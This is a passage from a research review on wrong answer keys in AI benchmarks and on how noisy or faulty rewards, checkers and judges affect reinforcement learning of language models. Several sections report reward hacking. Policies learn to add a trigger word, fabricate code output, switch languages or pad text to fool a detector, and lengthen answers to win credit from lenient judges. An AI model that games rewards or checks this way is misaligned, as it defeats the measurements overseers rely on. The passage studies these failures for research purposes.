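After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers out of four on 45 of the 462 remaining questions, nearly half of them in HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe several patterns in these failures, and a lack of physics knowledge is not a prominent one.

Sometimes the model answers a slightly different question. When asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, it found all three correctly (48, 16 and 128) in every attempt but then added their reciprocals. In other cases it misses a possibility. It accepted a claim that a certain material must be superconducting, although the question allows for electrons that can't move between sites, in which case no current can flow. It also sometimes applies a correct result where it doesn't hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four attempts used the motion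 of the centre of mass to relate the fragments' landing points, although the fragments may land at different times.

These are real errors that training with a correct key can fix, so the questions still provide useful training signal. A few of the 45 may be faulty questions. HLE-Physics has 19 of the 45, but only 12 of the questions that auditors reviewed there stayed in the set. So reviewers never checked at least seven of the 19 in the main audit, because the model had once given the accepted answer.

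### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, before the physics questions were audited. It used AI agents and human reviewers to check the questions against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

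Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the exam, responded in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting dissent, more than from disputes about particular molecules. A lone dissenter may have missed an obscure paper that supports the key, or may be the only reviewer who noticed the mistake.

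*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is the largest re-examination and covers all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, and several models attempted each question as a cross-check. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and set aside 689 whose validity it couldn't establish. The figure of 668 makes the exam look worse than it is, because many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders never read.

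The scores can be used to estimate how many changes mattered. On the questions with a revised statement or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full set of text questions, it rose ten points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If the whole gain came from the revised questions, they make up 10/38, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation for the other six models tested gives 24% to 29%.

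One of the revised questions concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. It asks what fraction of the draft the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics processors round slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer working with a real machine might prefer the original answer. The experts who revised the questions also saw corrections proposed by models, so some new keys could reflect the answers strong models tend to give.

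For comparison, the physicists found faults in at least 86 of 202 HLE-Physics questions, or 43%. Their standard was demanding, since they counted any missing assumption that the answer needs as a fault. But all of these estimates, from 15% to 43%, are well above the 2% to 6% that the audits of rubric criteria found.

### Why choosing hard questions collects faulty ones

Part of the explanation is how the exam's questions were selected. Phan and colleagues kept a submitted question only if leading models failed it, and they gave reviewers at most five minutes per question. A model nearly always fails a question with a wrong key, however much it knows, so faulty questions pass the filter almost automatically, while sound ones pass only if they are hard.

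Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer key. If a model matches the wrong key one time in ten, by luck or by making the same mistake as the author, it fails 45 of those 50. The stronger the model, the fewer of the other 950 it fails.

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions it fails | Faulty questions it fails | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
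| 60% | 380 | 45 | 11% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

If the makers keep only the questions a model fails, the share of faulty questions doubles when the model is weak and exceeds half when it is very strong. The calculation is the same as for the share of lost points, with whole questions in place of criteria.

UGPhysics is a real case of the bottom row. Ansari and colleagues drew 100 of its questions at random, and at least 18 were faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 22 of the 100, and 18 of those 22 (82%) were faulty. A "hard" version of UGPhysics built from that model's failures would therefore consist mostly of faulty questions.

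Benchmark builders have known for years that wrong answers in test sets distort results. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They also note that even after experts curated SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, later audits of software-engineering benchmarks found further defects. A few wrong labels are hard to notice when a model makes many mistakes of its own, but models now make fewer.

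HealthBench Professional offers one test of whether the same thing happens to rubrics, because it selects for difficulty. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to find weaknesses in the models, and that the set deliberately over-represents the hardest conversations. Yet when Kaul and Khurshid checked its clinical criteria, they found that only 2.8% contradicted guidelines.

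A likely reason is that the selection works on whole conversations. In a rubric with 12 criteria, a wrong one takes away perhaps a twelfth of the points, which rarely makes an easy conversation count as hard, whereas a wrong answer key takes away all the points for an exam question. The long rubrics of the original HealthBench should therefore limit the enrichment of errors fairly well. The short rubrics of HealthBench Professional give much weaker protection, since a single wrong criterion can halve the score.

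### Is any model near the ceiling on expert rubrics?

Faulty criteria can account for most lost points only once a model meets most of the sound criteria, so it matters how close current models are to doing that. The figures below are OpenAI's and are out of 100. The GPT-5 figures come from a chart published at the model's launch in August 2025, and the rest come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026.

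| Test | GPT-5 (thinking) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 67.2 | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 46.2 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | not yet released | 57.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Hard is a set of difficult conversations from HealthBench, and Consensus scores only the consensus criteria. The scores in the table are not adjusted for length, because OpenAI's GPT-5 chart mentions no such adjustment. OpenAI now prefers adjusted scores, which penalise answers above 2,000 characters and reward shorter ones. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted scores are 58.3 on HealthBench, 36.6 on Hard, 95.5 on Consensus and 64.7 on Professional.

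Surprisingly, GPT-5, a model from 2025, beat its successors by ten points. Its answers could have been longer and so met more criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points per 500 extra characters, so ten points corresponds to about 1,700 characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, so length would explain the whole difference if GPT-5's averaged about 3,500. OpenAI's chart doesn't give the length of GPT-5's answers, and changes in the test set-up may also have contributed.

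No model is near a perfect score on HealthBench as a whole, and faulty criteria can't be the main reason. GPT-6 Astra loses about 43 points in 100. If 5% of the points belonged to wrong criteria and the model lost all of them, they would account for roughly five of the 43, or 12%. Most of the loss must come from sound criteria that short answers don't meet, as with the physicians' answers in *ClinConsensus*.

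OpenAI nevertheless says that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models". In its internal tests, gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other held-out evaluations much better than gains on HealthBench did. A noise ceiling at 57 out of 100 is possible if good answers differ mainly in which optional points they include. An answer of 1,800 characters can't satisfy 12 or more criteria in full, and two models that satisfy different ones may be equally useful. This kind of noise can arise without any false criteria, but only if experts gave points for things that a good answer can omit, which makes those criteria similar to contested ones.

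Consensus is the one test where models look saturated. Every model in the table has scored between 95 and 96, and in August 2025 GPT-5's smaller "thinking-mini" version already scored 96.5, above the larger model. OpenAI's length penalty explains almost none of the missing points, since it is only 0.20 per 500 characters on this test. But these are also the best-checked criteria in HealthBench, so the last four or five points could as easily come from the judge, or from physicians disagreeing over whether a response meets a criterion, as from errors in the criteria.

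Models can still improve on HealthBench Professional. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in its ChatGPT for Clinicians product, and 43.7 for physicians. Five months later GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 after adjustment for length. The physicians' score means that the rubrics require more than a competent doctor normally writes, so it tells us little about the highest achievable score. GPT-6 Astra loses about 32 points before adjustment. If it lost all the points attached to the 2.8% of clinical criteria that guidelines contradict, those would make up about 9% of the loss. Adding every clinical criterion without a supporting guideline passage (10.5% in all) would raise that share to about a third, but many of the added criteria are probably sound.

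Wrong criteria also have a modest effect on reward differences in the 20-criterion model. If a policy met each sound criterion 57% of the time and each wrong one half the time, and 5% of criteria were wrong, the wrong ones would account for about 5% of the variance in reward. That is probably too low, because real policies don't miss criteria evenly. A policy that leaves out the same optional points in every answer can score 57 on HealthBench and still have many conversations where its answers differ in little except whether they meet a criterion that is wrong or in dispute.

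## What does a policy learn from rewards that are sometimes wrong?

Medical advice has no answer key, so it is hard to measure how much damage a wrong criterion does. Mathematics and programming are easier to study because they have reliable checkers. Researchers can corrupt a checker's rewards in a known way, train a policy on them, and then grade the policy with the uncorrupted checker. Most of these experiments give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, like a rubric with a single criterion.

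### Random errors weaken the signal

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Its errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is right and on nothing else the response contains. In that case, one number summarises their effect on training:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

On average, right answers earn a reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and wrong answers earn a reward equal to the false-positive rate. The gap between these two averages, called J, is 1 for a perfect checker.

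Suppose a policy gets half its answers right, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.55 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.50 gives right answers an average advantage of +0.70 and wrong ones −0.70, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect checker. Training still pushes the policy towards right answers, but only 70% as strongly.

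If both error rates are 50%, J is zero and the reward is random. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested these predictions by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first try.

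| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors slow a policy's learning but don't change what it eventually learns, as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, for example, a policy would need about twice as many steps as it would with error-free rewards. Their runs ended after 1,410 steps, when the policies trained on noisy rewards were still behind, so the results can't confirm this.

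The argument also leaves out the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The errors weaken the reward that moves the policy away from the reference model, but not the penalty that holds it back, so the policy settles closer to the reference model and longer training can't make up the difference.

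J also understates the slowdown for a strong policy, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5. When the policy is right half the time, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is half what a perfect checker would give. When it is right 95% of the time, the gap is only about a quarter of the perfect checker's, because random grading errors cause most of the spread in rewards.

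Two runs in the table have the same J of 0.3, and the one with false positives did worse. A policy that is right only 13% of the time gives the checker many wrong answers to accept, so with a 70% false-positive rate, only about 18% of rewarded answers are right. With a 70% false-negative rate, few answers are rewarded, but all of them are right. For a strong policy, the formula gives the opposite ranking. If a policy is right 95% of the time and the checker rejects 70% of right answers, then 93% of rejected answers are right, so a rejection is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

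### How much random error can a model tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that right answers to those problems earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of problems reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

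Llama-3.1-8B did much worse under the same treatment, and its accuracy fell to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training and limit their claim of robustness to models that already reason well.

Another of their experiments suggests that the 72% is weak evidence about how well models learn from noisy rewards. They rewarded Qwen only for using stock phrases such as "First, I need to", whether or not its answers were right. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, although it later fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from bringing out skills Qwen already had, and almost any reward that encourages step-by-step reasoning can do that.

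Qwen models may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that a sibling model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

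The effect of wrong rewards also depends on how they are distributed. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping rewards for individual answers would only slow training. But Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than two.

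Tolerance for reward errors also seems lower on open-ended questions, which are closer to medical advice. Lv and colleagues trained policies with three reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net four points, but beat the one from the 65% model by about 25. The least accurate reward model also gave scores bunched around the middle, which may partly explain its policy's poor result.

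### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A faulty checker usually makes the same mistake each time it sees a certain kind of response. Egashira and colleagues tested several such recurring errors in an arithmetic checker, including accepting answers close to the right one. Their problems are sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose this task because the right answer is always known and training with a correct checker raises accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step.

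Some of the altered checkers made random errors. Others rejected every correct answer that used a certain formatting mark, or accepted any response that contained a chosen word. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on its first try.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
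| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues define the four outcomes by how the true reward changes during training. In *ideal* training, the checker makes essentially no errors. In *delayed* training, the true reward lags behind the ideal but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it stops improving below that level, and in a *collapse*, it eventually falls. They use "similar" loosely, since they count random errors as causing delay even though OLMo solved only 80.0% of problems when the checker rejected a random half of its right answers.

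The two trigger words had very different effects because each led the model to write a different kind of answer. With "certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. But it earned the full reward even when it got the sum wrong, so the reward gave it no incentive to improve. With "python", the model learned to write code, make up the code's output and copy that into its answer. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

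To test this explanation, they ran about 60 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They measured how well each phrase goes with right answers by its *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if responses with the phrase are right more often than other responses to the same problem, and negative if less often. Four of the OLMo runs show the pattern.

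| Phrase that earns the reward | Responses with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When a reward mistakenly favors a phrase that tends to appear in right answers, the phrase spreads even if it starts out rare, and the true reward plateaus. If the phrase is common and tends to appear in wrong answers, it causes a collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without solving anything. A rare phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers usually dies out because right answers earn the reward more often, so training is almost normal.

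### Why the starting error rate doesn't predict the outcome

An audit before training measures how often a checker is wrong about the current policy's responses. Training changes those responses and therefore the error rate, so the starting rate can be misleading. Egashira and colleagues studied a checker that accepted answers within a range around the right one. When they halved the range by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but both models finished with lower accuracy, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

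A very high starting error rate can be fairly harmless if the policy can avoid the error. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words.

The same error can affect two models differently. The "python" error had no effect when the researchers started from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word.

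The effect of an error also depends on how consistently it is rewarded. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and trained almost normally. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This fits the average rewards, since a made-up answer containing "python" gets 0.8, and doing the arithmetic gets more only once the policy is right more than 80% of the time. An expert's wrong criterion rewards the error whenever the judge applies it correctly, so it is at the consistent end of this range.

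### When the wrong labels are the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used errors that look more like an expert's. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys made from its own wrong answers, so each key was wrong in a way that was plausible to the model. Earlier work had trained on such a set and reported little harm, but when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its supposedly wrong answers by hand, eight were right. After a full check, they removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

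Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys grew. The average drop over five mathematics tests was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. When all the keys were wrong, the policy earned more than twice as much reward during training as it did with correct keys, because it could easily reproduce its own mistakes. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which rewards reinforce the model's existing errors and discourage it from exploring alternatives.

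Corrections designed for random errors didn't help. With half the keys wrong, five alternatives to standard GRPO all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training with correct keys. One of them, a correction by Cai and colleagues that adjusts rewards according to the checker's error rates, failed even though it was given the true rates. Egashira and colleagues describe this correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Such a change can compensate for a weak signal, but it can't change which answer the key rewards.

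J also predicts poorly when every answer key is wrong. Right answers then never earn a reward, so J is negative and the theory for random errors predicts collapse. But on its first attempt at new problems, the policy did better than before training, and about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. This is probably because each key was wrong in its own way, so the policy could memorise wrong answers but found no wrong rule that applied to other problems. Keys made of random whole numbers, however, lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level, perhaps because the policy could earn a reward only by guessing.

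The paper's last experiment used real human errors. Models learned to turn questions into database queries, using answer keys from BIRD, a widely used human-annotated data set. A check of 600 examples found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, each scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original keys than on the corrected ones. This error rate is roughly 10 to 30 times what audits found for expert criteria, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to rubrics. But the experiment does show that human errors in the reward can harm the training of even large models.

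### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the type of error a checker makes matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final accuracy if training is short or uses a penalty. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Recurring errors that the policy can't exploit either erode accuracy gradually, as with the model's own wrong answers, or have little effect. In a programming study by Zhang that they cite, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed and the undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 steps.

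Much of the apparent conflict between the optimistic and pessimistic studies comes from how they chose the errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already favoured.

The evidence is narrow, as the survey acknowledges. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the trained policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several important results each come from a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Strong models might detect and exploit a faulty reward faster, or their behavior might be so firmly established that a faulty reward rarely changes it. The surveyed studies can't show which is true.

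### Where a wrong expert criterion falls

None of these experiments used rubrics written by experts, so applying their results to a wrong criterion is an inference. A wrong criterion is a systematic error because it applies the same mistaken standard each time its prompt comes up. Suppose a criterion rewards a false statement that accurate responses never contain. On its own, that criterion has error rates of 100% in both directions and a J of −1. If the other 19 criteria in the rubric are perfect, the average J is still 0.9, but such an average predicts training only when errors are random. Once the policy meets the other 19 criteria almost every time, most of the remaining differences in reward can come from the wrong one.

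A criterion is contested when competent experts accept both answers, so its J as a measure of quality is about zero. A random reward with a J of zero pushes the policy in no consistent direction, but a contested criterion always rewards the same side, so the policy can learn to take that side every time.

How far the lesson spreads probably depends on how many rubrics contain the same mistake.

| Mistake | Example | How far it could spread |
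|---|---|---|
| An isolated wrong fact | A criterion stating that an Intel division's revenue fell when it grew | Probably only that prompt |
| A bad act that the policy never tries | Points for aspirin in haemophilia | Nowhere, because no response earns the points |
| An outdated recommendation | Deciding on a statin from LDL cholesterol alone | Any conversation on that topic |
| Reflexive referral | Points for telling the user to see a doctor when there is no need | Any health conversation |

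The best evidence about isolated mistakes comes from training with wrong answer keys. The policy mainly improved less on new problems than it would have with correct keys, and the difference was only 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong. Audits found that about 2% to 6% of criteria are faulty, which suggests that isolated faulty criteria cause only a small loss. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong key corrupts the whole reward for a problem, while a wrong criterion corrupts only part of it. However, that part can become most of the signal for a policy that already scores near the maximum.

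A policy can learn a general behaviour from a mistake that many rubrics share, because the same behaviour earns points in many conversations. In HealthBench, this could happen most clearly through the 34 consensus statements, each of which applies to about 250 conversations on average. They are less likely to be wrong than ordinary criteria, but an error in one would recur far more often. Shared mistakes could also come from the habits of the people writing the criteria. HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote an average of about 185 criteria each, so a physician who relies on an old guideline or always advises a referral could put the same mistake in dozens of rubrics. Physicians who trained at the same time may make the same mistake.

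Even so, a policy would probably learn a shared mistake more slowly than it learned the triggers in the arithmetic experiments. In those experiments, every problem had the faulty checker, and the policy was exploiting the tolerance for near-misses almost fully after about 50 steps, or 3,200 problems. A mistake that appears in 250 of 5,000 conversations would need about 13 passes through the data to come up 3,200 times, and published rubric training sometimes makes only two passes. This comparison is only a rough guide because the models and learning rates differ so much.

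A wrong criterion also adds less to the reward than those triggers did. "Python" earned the whole reward, so the policy could stop doing arithmetic. In a rubric with 12 or more criteria, a needless referral earns only its own points, and the response must still meet the other criteria to score well. The policy will therefore probably give good answers with an unnecessary referral, much as with "Certainly", rather than collapse. An outdated recommendation is worse because it replaces the correct advice on that point, even if the rest of the answer stays good. With rubrics as short as HealthBench Professional's, a policy could earn half the reward or more from one wrong criterion while getting the rest of the answer wrong.

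## What has happened when policies were trained on flawed rubrics?

The experiments with answer keys used one criterion per problem and a fault that the researchers knew about. But in a single run on real rubrics, the judge can misread a response, the rubric can leave something out, and a criterion can be wrong. Most published runs provide evidence about the first two faults but very little about the third.

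### Judge errors that grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. They did two runs on each set of prompts, changing only the training judge. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel graded responses only for the evaluation, not for the reward.

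Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the point-weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's apparent new gains were false. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend, and between 19% and 28% in science. When the researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 percentage points.

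On a separate set of responses graded by medical experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did (a macro-F1 of 80.2, against 79.7 to 80.9), so some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge's results are harder to explain this way, because they also show up on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training. Under the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed near there.

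Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar split in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which they also trained on RubricHub rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard. For the largest policy, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. They point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift all of its scores up or down, so it could not explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose, but they concede that Sonnet's errors might have changed as the policy did.

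The same policy earned 98% of the available reward on its medical training prompts. At that level, a wrong criterion can account for about half of the reward differences in the 20-criterion model. But on HealthBench-Hard, about 40% of all criteria were marked as met by GPT-4o-mini but not by Sonnet, so the policy had probably met far fewer than 98% of its training criteria.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. The training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges on held-out conversations fell, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini. To find out why, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic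 statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some responses may never have contained the required content, which would have left little to delete.

Fan and Yoon blame vague criteria as well as careless judging. In one conversation, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. A criterion required the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but it got the points.

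A policy doesn't exploit every weakness in a judge, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who built eight known biases into judges. Policies began to exploit six after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to exploit. A wrong criterion that many rubrics share would act much like one of these biases, so this is some evidence that a policy might exploit it late or not at all.

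### When the judge is accurate and the responses still get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues' most important result for rubric design comes from the medical run with the strong judge, where they compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy gained and lost.

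| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics rarely penalize bad content. About 90% of their points reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a bit of formatting, and under 9% concern errors or content to avoid. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be padded or subtly false. The policy's responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. HealthBench is more balanced, with about 76% of its points for inclusion, but it has a similar weakness. *RubricRobustness*, which tested how HealthBench scores react to altered responses, found that irrelevant additions often had to affect more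 than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

The size of the loss depends on the instructions the judges followed when they had no rubric. Their prompt tied the rating for factual correctness to the number of false claims, with the lowest rating for five or more, and told them to rank a short accurate response above a long one with several mistakes. A longer response therefore loses even if its proportion of false claims is the same. This seems to be roughly what happened, since the policy's responses contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, as it met more of the inclusion criteria for a prompt. The instructions are defensible, because a patient who reads three false statements is arguably worse off than one who reads one, but a judge that gave more weight to thoroughness would have found a smaller loss.

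The overall rating also fell less on HealthBench conversations, by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's better balance of criteria. That balance can't explain the smaller drop, because the ratings were made without any rubric and the policy never trained on HealthBench. The conversations probably differ in how much they lead the policy to pad its responses.

### A signal for when to stop training

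Running three large models over every criterion takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge. This *self-internalization gap* estimates how far the policy has absorbed the rubric.

First they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses for each of 300 prompts. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those responses is with the rubric in view, and how probable it is with only the prompt. The gap is

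Δ = average of [log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, rubric)] / (number of tokens in y)

Here x is the prompt and y is a response written with access to the rubric. Such a response is normally less probable without the rubric, so Δ is negative. As the policy learns during training to write that way without the rubric, Δ rises towards zero.

Within each of the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. Under the weak judge, Δ and the panel's score both peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the peak of the training reward.

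The measure can't detect a faulty rubric. Under the strong judge, Δ kept rising until the end of training, so it didn't reveal the responses that the panel disliked when judging without the rubric. The gap also narrows when a policy absorbs a wrong criterion. The instructions for this measurement provide a partial safeguard by telling the policy to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood, but this helps only if the policy knows that the criterion is false.

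Even the untrained 7-billion-parameter model earned 75% of the medical points when it could read the rubric, and about 25% when it couldn't. Training under the weak judge raised its score without the rubric to 38% at best. The policy's main difficulty was knowing what the rubric's author wanted, and it could probably meet many wrong criteria just as easily once it knew of them.

### Is the trouble in the criteria or in adding them up?

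*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that missing criteria are only part of the explanation. The study trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For medicine, it used RubricHub's rubrics and then tested the policies on HealthBench for *coverage*, the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, and *appropriateness*, the score on the consensus criteria.

Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

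When a rubric adds up points, a response can make up for missing the most important item by meeting minor ones. A reminder to drink water may earn as much as the right decision about going to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase could change it.

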